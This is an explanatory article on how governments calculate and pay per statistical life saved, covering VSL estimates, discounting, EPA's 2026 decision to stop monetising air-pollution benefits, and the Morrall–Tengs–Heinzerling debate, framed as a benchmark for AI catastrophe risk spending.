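# What governments pay to save a life, and whether AI risk reduction is cheap by that standard

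## What does "cost per life saved" measure?

Cost per life saved is the net cost of a safety measure divided by the number of deaths that analysts expect it to prevent. Economists and regulators use it to compare measures as different as smoke detectors, speed limits and bans on workplace carcinogens. Academic rankings of this kind go back to the 1960s. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which reviews US federal regulations, published its first ranking, covering 50 rules, with the budget in 1992, according to its later budget chapter *Ranking Regulatory Investments in Public Health*. Some authors now apply the same arithmetic to an AI catastrophe, an event caused by AI systems that kills a large share of humanity. They ask whether reducing the risk of such an event is cheap or expensive compared with what governments already pay to prevent deaths.

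Two programmes that cost the same and prevent the same number of deaths can differ tenfold in their estimated cost per life saved, depending on who would have died, when, and how the analyst counts the deaths. So it helps to build the figure up from its parts.

### Statistical lives

The "life" in "cost per life saved" is a statistical life, meaning one expected death prevented by small risk reductions spread over many people. *Mortality Risk Valuation*, from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), gives an example. 100,000 people are asked what they would each pay to lower their own chance of dying in the next year by 1 in 100,000, and the average answer is $100. Together they would pay $10 million for a reduction in risk that would prevent, on average, one death among them that year. That $10 million is the group's value of a statistical life (VSL).

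Nobody in the example has put a price on their own certain death or anyone else's. EPA's regulations typically change a person's risk by at most about 1 in 1,000 a year, and the agency once proposed a less misleading unit, dollars per one-in-a-million chance of dying. In that unit, the $10 million becomes $10 per person (own calculation). Under federal guidance, the values do not apply to very large reductions in an individual's risk (Congressional Research Service, *How Agencies Monetize “Statistical Lives” Expected to Be Saved By Regulations*, 2010).

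The expected number of lives saved is the reduction in each person's probability of death multiplied by the number of people exposed. Reducing the risk by 1 in 100,000 for 500,000 people saves five statistical lives. The calculation doesn't depend on whether deaths occur together or separately, so we can use it to compare seat belts with measures to prevent catastrophes. For example, preventing one death every year and eliminating a yearly 1-in-1,000 chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people both save one expected life a year.

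### From costs to a price per life

The formula is short:

> Cost per life saved = (total cost − cost savings and non-fatal benefits) ÷ expected lives saved

Total cost means cost to society. OMB counts spending by firms, states and private citizens as well as by the federal government, so much of what "governments pay" for safety is money that governments require others to pay.

A road barrier that prevents deaths also prevents broken legs and wrecked cars, so the value of those other benefits should be subtracted from its cost before dividing by the number of lives saved. Graham and Vaupel (1981), in *Value of a Life*, computed this ratio for 57 comparisons between policies, drawn from 35 American studies. In 13 of them, the other benefits covered the entire cost, so the lives were saved at no net cost. Such programmes are worth having, but the ratio can't be used to rank them. A programme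 that saves $10 million and one life scores minus $10 million per life, which looks better than the minus $1 million scored by a programme that saves the same money and ten lives. Cost per life is more often overstated in fields where the side benefits are hard to price, because an analyst without a monetary estimate for them has nothing to subtract.

Cost per life saved also depends on what the analyst compares the programme with. Graham and Vaupel used the additional cost per additional life saved of going from one policy to the next. For acrylonitrile, an industrial carcinogen, tightening the limit from 2 parts per million to 1 cost about eight times as much per life as going from no new rule to 2. Tightening it again to 0.2 cost about 48 times as much per life as that first step (own calculation from their figures). An average over all three steps would have hidden how expensive the last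 one was.

A hypothetical programme costs $130 million today, lowers the risk of death by 1 in 100,000 for 2 million people, and prevents injuries and damage worth $30 million. Its net cost is $100 million and it saves 20 expected lives, so it costs $5 million per life saved. The table shows the effect of changing one or two assumptions at a time.

| Assumption | Benefit counted | Price |
|---|---|---|
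| Basic case | 20 lives | $5.0 million per life |
| Injuries and damage left out | 20 lives | $6.5 million per life |
| Each person saved gains 41 years | 820 life-years | $122,000 per life-year |
| Each person saved gains 16 years | 320 life-years | $313,000 per life-year |
| Deaths lie 20 years ahead, discounted at 3% | 11.1 lives | $9.0 million per life |
| Deaths lie 20 years ahead, discounted at 7% | 5.2 lives | $19.3 million per life |
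| 16 years gained, 20 years ahead, discounted at 7% | 83 life-years | $1.2 million per life-year |

*Own calculation for an invented programme, in US dollars at constant prices. All costs fall today.*

**Life-years.** Graham and Vaupel estimated that people killed in car crashes lose 41 years of life on average and people killed by cancer lose 16. (The 41 is probably too high, since crash victims may be more accident-prone than other people. The paper cites another estimate of 25.) The argument for counting life-years is that programmes can only postpone deaths. Critics reply that this method discriminates against old people. In a 2003 analysis, the US EPA tried valuing older people's statistical lives at 37% less than younger people's. Protests led the agency to drop the adjustment, and Congress then barred funding for analyses that used one.

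Counting life-years instead of lives has made little difference to how programmes rank. Among the 44 comparisons with a positive cost, Graham and Vaupel found a rank correlation of 0.98 between cost per life and cost per life-year. The sample was American and the studies were rough, as Graham and Vaupel acknowledge, but the pattern has a clear explanation. Accident prevention was cheap per life and also saved the young, so counting life-years widened the gaps between programmes but barely changed their order.

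**Discounting** reduces future costs and benefits by a yearly percentage so that analysts can compare them with present ones. *Accounting Methods under EO 14192*, from OIRA, the office inside OMB that reviews regulations, gives a current example. At 7% a year, a continuing cost of $200 million counts as $187 million in 2024 terms if it begins in 2025, $175 million if it begins in 2026 and $163 million if it begins in 2027.

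Few people object to discounting money. Discounting deaths sounds worse, but OMB defends it with an argument about delay. Suppose the analyst discounts costs at 7% and doesn't discount lives. Putting the invented programme off by a year then lowers the present value of its cost to $93.5 million while it still saves 20 lives, so the price falls from $5 million to $4.7 million per life (own calculation). Each further year of delay makes it cheaper again, so it would always look better to wait. The argument is sound if the same 20 deaths can still be prevented after the delay, which may not be true of a danger that has to be dealt with by a certain date. It also doesn't settle which discount rate to use. OMB's 2003 guidance has agencies show results at both 3% and 7%, and for deaths 20 years away, using 7% instead of 3% more than doubles the price per life.

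### Price paid, official value and tolerable risk

The $5 million in the basic case is what the programme spends per statistical life saved. People often mistake it for what a government thinks a life is worth. The philosopher Jonathan Wolff calls the first figure the cost of preventing a fatality and the second, which the relevant regulations set, the value of preventing a fatality. A cost-benefit test compares the two. Agencies derive the official value mainly from surveys and from the extra pay that workers receive in dangerous jobs, and EPA's default is $7.4 million in 2006 dollars. The invented programme, if the deaths it prevents were 20 years off and the official value were $10 million, would pass at a discount rate of 3% and fail at 7%.

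Unlike both of these, a tolerable-risk limit sets a maximum yearly probability of death or disaster. Those subject to the limit must meet it whatever the cost, or may weigh the cost only once they are below it. US law allows standards of this general sort. EPA notes that most environmental statutes do not require cost-benefit analysis and that some, including the air-quality provisions of the Clean Air Act, prohibit it.

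Anyone can still calculate a price per life afterwards, but nobody chose that price. Suppose a rule caps each neighbour's yearly risk of death from a chemical plant at 1 in 100,000, and a plant that imposes a risk of 1 in 10,000 can comply for $1 million a year. With 50,000 neighbours, the rule saves 4.5 expected lives a year at about $222,000 each. With 50 neighbours, it costs about $222 million per expected life saved (own calculation). The rule is meant to give each neighbour the same protection, however many there are, so the higher figure does not prove that it is wasteful.

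### What a decision reveals

Economists also try to infer the value of a life from governments' actual decisions, rather than from the value officials state. They call the implied value revealed willingness to pay. The approach dates back to at least 1977, when Card and Mooney's *What is the monetary value of a human life?* listed three possible bases for pricing life-saving: people's productive capacity, their own valuations, and the values implied by the decisions of Britain's National Health Service.

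If a government adopts a measure that costs $20 million per life saved, the decision suggests that it values a statistical life at $20 million or more. It might have been willing to pay $50 million, but we can't tell from the decision. Rejecting the measure would suggest a value below $20 million.

A single decision often gives only a one-sided bound on the value a government places on a life, and that bound is often useless. *Federal Agency Valuations of Human Life* (Gillette and Hopkins 1988) takes two regulations from opposite ends of the records of the US Office of Management and Budget. A 1980 rule on space heaters cost $70,000 per life saved, and a 1979 ban on the hormone DES in cattle feed cost $132 million (US dollars, with no price year stated). On a strict comparison of costs and benefits, adopting the heater rule implies a value of at least $70,000, and rejecting the DES ban would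 imply a value below $132 million. Hardly anyone would have doubted either bound. A decision is more informative when a government accepts an expensive measure or rejects a cheap one.

Many decisions taken together are better evidence of the value agencies place on a life in practice than any single very high price, because they can show the cost above which agencies usually decline to act. Gillette and Hopkins cite a 1987 review by Travis and colleagues of 132 federal decisions on cancer risk. In that review, four agencies tended to regulate vigorously when saving a life cost less than $2 million, and not when it cost much more.

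Even then, the inference holds only if the decision-makers believed the estimate, mainly wanted to save lives, and could have refused. In practice, each of these conditions sometimes fails.

It is doubtful that decision-makers believed an estimate if it was vague or if someone else made it after the decision. For an EPA rule on the by-products of disinfecting drinking water, OMB reported between 0 and 5,130 life-years saved per year, and a cost per life-year anywhere from less than zero to infinite. We can't infer anything about the value of a life from EPA's decision to adopt the rule, because the decision is consistent with any value.

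Saving lives may also have been only part of the aim. OMB put EPA's rule on nitrogen oxides from power plants and other sources at $373,000 to $714,000 per life-year (United States, 2001 dollars), but noted that the estimate left out possible gains in respiratory health, crops and ecosystems, and some possible reductions in deaths. Officials who cared about those benefits could approve the rule even if they valued a year of life at much less than that. Gillette and Hopkins note more generally that an implied value may be a by-product of a decision made for other reasons. Similarly, a government that turns down a cheap measure may not place a low value on life, because it may lack the legal authority to act or expect the measure to fail.

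A rule's cost per life saved can reveal how much an agency values a life only if the agency was free not to issue the rule. In January 2010, the US Federal Railroad Administration issued a rule on automatic train-control systems. According to the Congressional Research Service, the agency valued each statistical life at $6 million, and the prevented deaths at $175 million to $269 million over 20 years (2009 dollars). But a 2008 law, passed after several deadly accidents, already required railways to install the systems, so the agency did not reveal its own valuation by issuing the rule, whatever the cost per life. If anyone revealed one, it was Congress, which acted more than a year before the agency published those figures.

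No one can count the deaths that a grant for AI safety research prevented last year, so its cost per life saved can't be measured directly. Instead, we can choose a price per life, such as one that governments have paid elsewhere, and calculate how many lives the spending would have to save to match it. At $10 million per life, a programme costing $1 billion must save 100 expected lives (own calculation). How much it would have to reduce the probability of catastrophe to do so depends on how many people the catastrophe would kill.

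## What do governments say a life is worth, and do they still use the figure?

The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) sets the VSL at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. An official figure like this is an obvious benchmark for spending on AI risk, though other governments use much lower ones. And in January 2026, the EPA stopped assigning a dollar value to the health benefits of cutting fine particles and ozone. Those health benefits had made up most of the dollar benefits of many of its air rules.

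### How economists estimate the figure

Most American estimates come from the labour market. Economists collect data on workers' pay, the death rates in their industries and occupations, and other things that affect pay. They then fit an equation of this kind:

> yearly pay = a + b × (yearly deaths per 10,000 workers) + effects of education, experience, region and so on

The coefficient b is the extra annual pay per worker that goes with one more death per 10,000 workers a year. If b is $1,000, 10,000 workers together receive an extra $10 million a year for accepting one more expected death among them, so the VSL is $10 million (own illustration).

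The main weakness is that b also reflects anything else about dangerous jobs that the economist failed to measure. Roofing, for example, is hot, dirty and seasonal as well as dangerous. Each $100 of error in b moves the VSL by $1 million, so if $200 of the $1,000 compensates roofers for the heat and dirt, the true VSL is $8 million. The error can also go the other way, because people who mind danger less will take risky jobs for less extra pay than others would demand.

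Surveys avoid this problem by asking people what they would pay for a stated reduction in risk. They can also cover people who earn no wages, such as children and pensioners. But respondents don't have to pay what they offer, and they often give similar answers for very different risks. Someone who offers $50 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk implies a VSL of $5 million. If they also offer $50 to remove a risk ten times as large, they imply a VSL of $500,000 (own illustration).

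### What the official figures are

The Department of Transportation's VSL was $9.1 million for 2012 and has risen by 56% since. The department set the method in 2013, when it averaged nine wage studies, and analysts now adjust the result each year for inflation and growth in real incomes. Consumer price inflation alone would have raised the figure to about $12.4 million by 2024 (own calculation), compared with the official $13.7 million. The difference reflects higher incomes, so the rise is not evidence that Americans have become more averse to risk.

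| Body | Official value | Price year | In 2024 US dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Department of Transportation | $13.7 million | 2024 | $13.7 million |
| US health department (HHS), central value in its 2016 guidelines | $9.0 million | 2013 | $12.1 million |
| US EPA, default value | $7.4 million | 2006 | $11.5 million |
| Australia, Office of Impact Analysis | A$5.3 million | 2022 | about $4 million |
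| UK, transport department value used with the Treasury's Green Book | about £2 million | 2020 | about $3 million |

*The last column is an own calculation. It adjusts for consumer prices only and converts at 2024 market exchange rates.*

HHS and EPA also adjust their values for income growth when they apply them, which brings those values closer to the transport figure. EPA's value is based on 26 studies published between 1974 and 1991, 21 of which used wages. The British figure is much lower, partly because British incomes are lower and partly because it comes from 1990s surveys. Under the Green Book, the Treasury's manual for appraising public spending, analysts also value life-years in some health appraisals.

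The US Consumer Product Safety Commission, which regulates goods such as toys and furniture, recommended a separate VSL of $26 million for children, twice the adult value, in its *Notice of Availability of Final Guidance for Estimating Value per Statistical Life* (2024). On 24 February 2026 the Commission withdrew the guidance (Federal Register, 2026) and returned to one value for all ages, adjusted for inflation and other economic factors.

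The Commission gave four reasons. No other federal agency doubled the value for children. Under the guidance, the value of protecting a person would halve on their 18th birthday. Courts had recently struck down Commission rules over faulty cost-benefit work, so using an untested multiplier risked lawsuits. Finally, the evidence was thin. The report behind the guidance relied on four survey studies, two of them from outside the United States, with samples such as parents in Milan and Orlando. Some of the differences the studies found between children and adults were not statistically significant, and all the studies concerned deaths from illness, whereas the Commission deals with dangerous products.

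The complaint about evidence is the strongest of the four. It shows that these surveys can't support a factor of exactly two, though parents may still value a child's safety more than their own. The economist Lisa Robinson, who co-wrote the research the Commission relied on, had told it that the ratio was uncertain.

The Federal Register notice also cites a median American VSL of about $7 million from market data, about half the transport department's figure. Most of the gap is inflation. The $7 million comes from a review by the economists Kip Viscusi and Joseph Aldy and is in 2000 dollars, equivalent to about $12.8 million in 2024 dollars (own calculation).

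### Circular A-4 and the discount rate

OMB's guidance on regulatory analysis, Circular A-4, has never set a single VSL for every agency. The 2003 version gives a range whose upper end is $10 million in 2001 dollars, or roughly $16 million in 2023 dollars according to the Commission. But it does require two specific discount rates, 3% for the rate at which people trade present for future consumption and 7% for the return on private investment.

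In November 2023 the Biden administration replaced both rates with a default of 2%. The law firm Bergeson & Campbell reports that the default would apply to effects up to 2079 and then fall gradually to 1.1%. OMB had proposed 1.7% in its April draft, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. The revision kept recommendations to consider effects worldwide and to give weight to who gains and who loses.

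The revision lasted just over a year. In January 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14192, directing OMB to revoke it and reinstate the 2003 text. EDGI is a group that monitors federal environmental data. Its *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* reports an objection that the law requires peer review of such guidance. Nearly ten months after the order, OMB had not called for a review. EPA's software for estimating the health effects of air pollution still used a default discount rate of 2%, and the agency was telling staff to enter the reinstated rates manually.

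Economists did not uniformly support either version. Viscusi, who helped peer-review the Biden revision, criticises it in *Circular A-4 Peer Review Comments and Guidance for Future Revisions*, but thinks OMB was right to revisit such an old document.

The prescribed discount rates for regulations are again 3% and 7%. Spending programmes, which would include federal grants for AI safety research, come under a separate document, Circular A-94. OMB's director reinstated its 1992 version, which sets a standard rate of 7% for cost-benefit analysis, on 8 April 2025 (Vought (2025), in *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*). OMB publishes lower rates each year in an appendix for choices such as whether to lease or buy, but these do not apply to regulatory analysis or to cost-benefit analysis of public investment (Office of Management and Budget (2026), in *Discount Rates for Cost-Effectiveness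 Analysis of Federal Programs*).

When benefits are far off, the discount rate matters more than the differences between American agencies' VSLs. A statistical life valued at $10 million and saved 50 years from now has a present value of $3.7 million at a 2% discount rate, $2.3 million at 3% and $340,000 at 7% (own calculation, constant prices).

### What the EPA changed in January 2026

The change appears in EPA's *Economic Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review* (2026), which accompanied a rule on emissions from gas turbines. EPA wrote that it was "no longer monetizing benefits from PM2.5 and ozone", where PM2.5 means particles up to 2.5 micrometres across, small enough to get deep into the lungs. EPA said it would keep quantifying emissions but would not put a money value on their effects until it was confident enough in the modelling.

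To put a dollar value on the benefits of a pollution limit, EPA used to estimate how many tons of pollution the limit would prevent, how much that would lower concentrations in the air, and how many early deaths the cleaner air would prevent. It then multiplied the number of deaths prevented by the VSL. Sometimes it used an average benefit per ton instead of full modelling.

EPA says it stopped because the results gave the public "a false sense of precision". The average per ton ignores local differences in weather, chemistry and population. The effects of low concentrations are also harder to measure, and they matter more as the air gets cleaner. EPA listed the valuation of deaths among its uncertainties, but most of its complaints concern earlier steps in the calculation.

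EPA did not announce a new VSL, and its January statement covered only two pollutants, so a New York Times headline saying that EPA had put the value of human life at "Zero Dollars" misdescribed the policy. In the accounts of a particular rule, though, the effect can be the same as a value of zero. For the turbine rule, EPA reported net savings to industry of $34 million to $87 million (United States, 2024 dollars, present value at 3%, for 2025 to 2032). The rule tightens limits for some turbines and loosens them for others, but EPA gave no dollar figure for the health gains from the tighter limits or the harm from the looser ones.

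The sums left out can be large. The Biden-era EPA estimated that its tighter standard for fine particles would prevent up to 4,500 premature deaths by 2032, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA says it will stop calculating healthcare savings from key air pollution* (2026). The journalist Umair Irfan puts the health benefits at $46 billion, which EPA calculated in 2017 dollars. That is about $10.2 million per death avoided (own calculation), close to the VSL because avoided deaths make up nearly all of the benefit.

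Critics agree that the estimates are uncertain but don't think that justifies leaving them out. Joseph Goffman, who ran EPA's air office under President Biden, told Hirji in *EPA will no longer consider value of human health benefits* that the agency could publish a range, as it had before. Caroline Cecot, a law professor at George Washington University, adds in The Regulatory Review's *Benefit-Cost Analysis Under Threat* that costs are uncertain too, and that EPA cited no new science to justify the change.

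The turbine analysis supports the critics. EPA didn't know how many large, high-efficiency turbines companies would build under the looser limit, so it assumed two to four every five years and published the savings as a range. It could have done the same for deaths. EPA's point about low concentrations is stronger, but the agency could address it by reporting deaths above and below the legal air-quality standard separately, which it says it will investigate.

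EPA's spokespeople say that "not monetizing" does not mean "not considering", and its administrator, Lee Zeldin, said that the agency still considers lives saved when it sets limits. Its written commitment covers tons of emissions but not deaths. According to Mother Jones' *Trump’s EPA is using this sneaky tactic to let nasty industries foul* (2026), a critical essay first published by Slate, EPA has stopped estimating the number of lives saved. If so, outsiders who want to apply their own VSL to the agency's results have to model the deaths first.

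Whether the law lets EPA do this is separate from whether it should. Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) points out that the demand for cost-benefit analysis comes mainly from presidential orders, not the Clean Air Act. Jeffrey Holmstead, who ran EPA's air office under George W. Bush, said in an NPR report carried by GBH that the courts require EPA to consider costs and benefits, but not in any particular way. He also said that a sophisticated analysis has to express both in dollars. Opponents rely on a more general rule, that an agency acts unlawfully if it ignores an important aspect of the problem.

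The courts have not yet settled whether EPA may leave monetised health benefits out of its analyses. On 24 February 2026, the day the Consumer Product Safety Commission published its defence of consistent federal methods, EPA published its repeal of stricter mercury limits for power plants, again without monetised health benefits. Health groups and states challenged the repeal in March. The National Law Review's *The EPA’s MATS Repeal May Signal a Broader Shift on Ancillary Benefits* (2026) reported on 23 June that the federal appeals court in Washington had not yet received significant arguments on the merits. On 26 June the same court refused to let EPA abandon the 2024 standard for fine particles (Daly, *Appeals court rejects Trump EPA bid to abandon rule restricting deadly soot*, 2026), but that case was about the standard, not how to value its benefits. By August, according to Mother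 Jones, EPA had extended its approach to nitrogen oxides and sulphur dioxide, and to rules on vehicles and wood products.

### Is there one official benchmark?

The American range is fairly stable. The three US values in the table are within about 20% of each other in 2024 dollars, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission removed the most conspicuous outlier when it returned to a single value. Governments in general don't share one figure. A $1 billion programme has to save about 70 expected lives to match a price of $14.2 million per life, and about 330 to match the British figure of roughly $3 million (own calculation). Anyone who compares AI spending with "what governments pay" therefore needs to specify the government, the agency, the price year and, for distant benefits, the discount rate.

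EPA's change leaves the American figure for the value of a life unchanged, but if the agency issues air rules without estimating deaths, readers can't tell from those rules what officials were willing to pay to prevent one. Older rules are better evidence of the prices actually paid, because agencies published estimates of both costs and lives saved.

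## What have road, workplace and environmental rules cost per life saved?

Most of the prices people quote for American safety rules come from two lists. John Morrall, an economist at OMB, published one in 1986. Its prices run from $100,000 per life for collapsible steering columns to $72 billion for a limit on formaldehyde in workplaces (1984 dollars). Tammy Tengs and colleagues at Harvard published the other, which covers 587 measures, in 1995. On both lists, preventing accidents is usually cheap and controlling carcinogens is usually expensive. The law professor Lisa Heinzerling objects that the highest prices depend heavily on the authors' assumptions and that many of them were never paid.

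### Morrall's 44 rules

Morrall's *A Review of the Record* (1986) covers the federal rules for which agencies had published reasonably complete estimates of risks, costs and benefits. Agencies had adopted 26 of these rules, proposed 10 and rejected eight.

He began with the agencies' own forecasts. He subtracted the benefits that the agency had priced, such as less property damage, from each rule's cost. He converted non-fatal harms into lives, counting 50 hospitalisations or two permanent disabilities as one death. Then he discounted costs and lives at 10% a year.

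He also changed some forecasts that he thought too optimistic. If an agency gave a range of risks and relied on the highest, he used a middle figure or the one that seemed most reliable. In 12 cases he took an estimate from a published study instead. Agencies sometimes assumed that a safety rule would prevent every accident of the relevant kind, and he often cut that to about half. He mostly left the agencies' cost estimates alone.

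The rules below come from *The Cost of Various Risk-Reducing Regulations per Life Saved*, a reprint of his table.

| Rule | Year and status | Lives saved a year | Cost per life, 1984 dollars | Cost per life, 2024 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsible steering columns | 1967, adopted | 1,300 | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| Air bags or automatic seat belts | 1984, adopted | 1,850 | $300,000 | $900,000 |
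| Chloroform and similar chemicals in drinking water | 1979, adopted | 322 | $300,000 | $900,000 |
| Stronger car side doors | 1970, adopted | 480 | $1.3 million | $3.9 million |
| Asbestos in workplaces | 1972, adopted | 396 | $7.4 million | $22 million |
| Arsenic in workplaces | 1978, adopted | 11.7 | $92.5 million | $279 million |
| Benzene from maleic anhydride plants | 1984, rejected | 0.029 | $820 million | $2.5 billion |
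| Formaldehyde in workplaces | 1985, proposed | 0.010 | $72 billion | $217 billion |

*United States. The last column is an own calculation, using consumer prices.*

The formaldehyde proposal would have saved one life a century. Dividing even a modest cost by so few lives gives an enormous cost per life. The highest figure in a 1997 version of the list, reprinted in the Cato Institute's *Health and Safety*, is $6.8 trillion per life (1990 dollars), for a rule on waste from wood preservatives. Nobody spent that much, which is more than the American economy produced in 1990.

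The adopted rules had a median cost of $2 million per life saved. The average was higher, at $23 million, because a few of the rules were expensive. The rejected rules had a median cost of $289 million. Among adopted and proposed rules together, the median was $500,000 for safety rules and $37.6 million for rules on cancer. Morrall calculated that at those prices, $1 billion could save 2,000 lives through safety regulation or 27 through cancer regulation.

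All these figures count each rule once, however many people it protects. Most of the lives were cheap to save even though many of the rules were expensive. Four rules on vehicle design accounted for 75% of the lives that the adopted rules saved, at an average of about $350,000 per life (own calculation, 1984 dollars).

Morrall attributed much of the gap between safety and cancer rules to the law. Safety statutes usually require measures that are "reasonable" or "practicable", while several health statutes require something close to absolute protection. *Saving Lives* (Morrall 2003) extended the list to 76 rules issued between 1967 and 2001. Cancer rules were still less cost-effective than safety rules, while heart disease rules, like safety rules, were relatively cheap.

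### The Harvard list

Tengs and colleagues (1995) searched for published economic analyses of measures that reduce the risk of premature death, including medical treatment and advice from doctors. They kept analyses that were in English, covered measures relevant to the United States and gave enough information to calculate a cost per life-year saved. The median cost per life-year, in 1993 dollars, was $42,000 across all measures, $19,000 for medicine, $48,000 for injury reduction and $2.8 million for toxin control.

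These medians can be converted roughly into costs per life saved. At the 5% discount rate that Tengs used, a 40-year-old with 39 years left has about 17 discounted life-years, so the median injury measure cost $800,000 per life. Someone with 14 years left has about 10, so the median toxin control cost $28 million per life. In the same 1993 dollars, Morrall's medians for safety and cancer are about $700,000 and $52 million (own calculations). Some of the same rules appear on both lists, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the lists were independent.

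### Heinzerling's criticism

Heinzerling, in *Regulatory costs of mythic proportions* (1998), points out that many of the most expensive rules in Morrall's table never took effect. Agencies had often rejected them because the costs outweighed the benefits, which shows that agencies did consider costs. Critics of regulation still cited the cost figures for these rules as proof that agencies ignore costs.

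Excluding the unadopted rules greatly lowers the top of the range, but the spread is still large. The costliest adopted rule, the ban on DES in cattle feed, cost 1,320 times as much per life saved as the steering column rule (own calculation).

Heinzerling's other main objection is to how Morrall counted lives. Morrall estimated that the arsenic rule would save 11.7 lives a year. Because those people would otherwise have died of cancer decades later, he discounted the 11.7 lives at 10%, to about 0.35, and divided the cost by that number.

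These figures imply that the rule cost about $32 million a year, since it saved 0.35 discounted lives a year at $92.5 million each. Discounting at 10% a year reduces 11.7 lives to 0.35 if the lives are saved about 37 years after the spending. Here is the rule's cost per life saved at other discount rates.

| Discount rate for lives | Lives counted per year | Cost per life, 1984 dollars | Cost per life, 2024 dollars |
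|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.7 | $2.8 million | $8.4 million |
| 3% | 3.9 | $8.2 million | $25 million |
| 7% | 1.0 | $33 million | $101 million |
| 10% (Morrall) | 0.35 | $92.5 million | $279 million |

*Own calculation. It treats the delay as a single lag and holds the yearly cost fixed.*

The arsenic rule costs less per life saved than the US transport department's official value of $13.7 million if future lives count in full, and more at each of the other discount rates. Morrall's 10% is higher than either rate OMB now prescribes, but not discounting at all is also unusual.

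As with arsenic, discounting raised the estimated cost per life saved by a 1997 workplace limit on the solvent methylene chloride. OMB assumed that cancers would appear 20 years after exposure and discounted at 7%, which reduced the 34 lives saved each year to 8.8 and put the cost at $12.7 million per life (2001 dollars). Without discounting, the cost would have been $3.3 million (own calculation).

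Morrall's earlier estimates also suggest how much the method matters. The magazine *Regulation* (1981) reported that he and Ivy Broder had estimated the cost per cancer death averted at $20.2 million for the arsenic limit, $4.5 million for the limit on coke-oven emissions and $3.5 million for the limit on acrylonitrile. By 1986 his figures were $92.5 million, $61.8 million and $37.6 million, increases too large for inflation to explain.

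Heinzerling calculates that all but two of Morrall's 44 rules cost less than $5 million per life saved if analysts accept the agencies' risk estimates and don't discount lives. She adds that even these figures are too high, because they don't count the non-fatal illness and ecosystem damage that the rules prevent.

### How the economists replied

In the original article, Morrall defended discounting lives as well as costs. If only costs are discounted, he argued, a rule that saves 100 people in ten years looks better than an equally expensive one that saves 99 people now. He wrote in his 2003 paper that most of the specific criticism rests on "misrepresentations and mistakes". The legal scholar Donohue (1999), in *Why we should discount the views of those who discount discounting*, also sided with the economists.

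Morrall also had a reason for lowering the risk estimates. He argued that agencies tend to exaggerate what their rules achieve, more so for cancer than for accidents, where the data are better. He thought his corrections were too small and that the cancer rules cost even more per life saved than his figures showed. His change for the sterilising gas ethylene oxide looks like an improvement, because it replaced an estimate extrapolated from an animal experiment with one based on human data. Heinzerling replies that how far to trust animal studies, and whether to act on the highest plausible risk, depends partly on how a society chooses to deal with uncertainty.

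Tengs defended discounting with OMB's argument that, without it, waiting would always look better than acting now, a problem known as the Keeler-Cretin paradox. In *Reply to Dr. Tengs' Response*, Heinzerling (2002) calls this argument "fantastical". She gave better reasons for rejecting it in an earlier article. The cost of saving lives may rise, and nobody can go back and prevent an exposure that has already happened, but neither reason shows that the right discount rate is zero.

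Heinzerling makes the stronger case about the highest prices in the table. Prices in the hundreds of millions or billions come mostly from rules that agencies never adopted, and the 10% discount rate greatly inflates the price for slow-acting hazards. But the order of the two groups holds up better. The arsenic rule still costs about 80 times as much per life saved as the steering column rule at a 3% discount rate, and about 28 times as much without discounting (own calculations).

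### The claim about 60,000 lives

In a second study, Tengs and John Graham asked what would happen if Americans spent the same money on different measures. For 185 measures with national data, they collected the cost, the effect and the percentage of eligible people already receiving each one in 1992. They then calculated how to divide the total spending to save the most lives. They concluded that the same money could save 60,200 more lives a year, or that the country could save as many lives as before and spend $31.1 billion less a year (early-1990s dollars).

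According to a National Center for Policy Analysis (NCPA) summary of Tengs's work, heart transplants cost about $253 million a year and added about 1,600 years of life, or $158,000 per life-year. If the same money could instead buy life-years at the medical median of $19,000, it would add about 13,300 (own calculation). That may not be possible, because a cheap measure can't absorb more money once everyone who needs it has it.

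Graham called the existing pattern of spending "statistical murder". In testimony to Congress, he cited the 60,000 lives as evidence that the regulatory system needed reform. Heinzerling (2002) raises several objections to this in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*.

The study may have reallocated money that nobody was spending. EPA never put into effect 79 of the study's 90 environmental measures, but Tengs testified that she and Graham had assumed no implementation for only 20 of all 185 measures. So they must have treated at least 59 of the 79 unimplemented measures as partly or fully in place.

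The list also contains duplicates. Controls on radioactive emissions from elemental phosphorus plants appear five times because different analysts had studied them. In the larger list of 587, controls on arsenic from glass plants appear once at $2.3 million per life-year and once at $51 million. If the calculation moved money from the second entry to the first, the resulting gain came only from the difference between two analysts' estimates.

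The gains had little to do with regulators. More than half came from medicine and about 5% from toxin control. Reallocating money within EPA's own programmes accounted for less than 2%.

Tengs replied that the study was never about the regulatory system or EPA, and called describing it that way a "grave and deliberate misrepresentation". She also said experts had told the researchers that some toxin controls were partly in place even though no agency had required them. Heinzerling doubts that companies voluntarily adopt controls that cost millions of dollars per life saved. She asked which measures the researchers had counted as implemented, and says she never got an answer.

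Without that information, nobody outside the project can say how much of the 60,200 would remain after a correction. A large part may, since most of it came from medicine and injury prevention, where Heinzerling's complaint about unadopted rules is weaker. But the study's own results show that Graham was wrong to use the figure against regulators, as Tengs more or less concedes in reply.

### More recent rules

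OMB's own list covers ten rules from 1995 to 2000. In 2001 dollars, padding car interiors against head injuries cost $665,000 to $705,000 per life saved, standards for child car seats cost $1.5 million to $4.9 million, and protection for people working on railway tracks cost $7 million. For two of the ten rules, other benefits covered the full cost. OMB again found that safety rules tended to cost less per life saved than health rules, although it warned that the sample was not random.

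Agencies' impact analyses for four later rules give an even wider range.

| Rule | Agency's forecast | Cost per life | In 2024 dollars | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine particles in air, 2024 | $590 million and up to 4,500 deaths avoided in 2032 | $130,000 (2017 dollars) | $170,000 | Still in force after a June 2026 court ruling |
| Automatic emergency braking, 2024 | $354 million and 360 lives a year | $1.0 million (2020 dollars) | $1.2 million | Deadline of September 2029 in the rule as issued |
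| Rear-view cameras, 2014 | Injuries converted into lives | $16–26 million (2010 dollars) | $23–38 million | Applied to all new cars from May 2018 |
| Automatic train control, 2010 | $9.5–13.2 billion and 29–45 lives over 20 years | about $300 million (2009 dollars) | about $440 million | Railways completed installation in 2020 |

*United States. The 2024 dollars are own calculations, as are the costs per life for particles, braking and trains. The figures for particles and braking do not subtract non-fatal benefits.*

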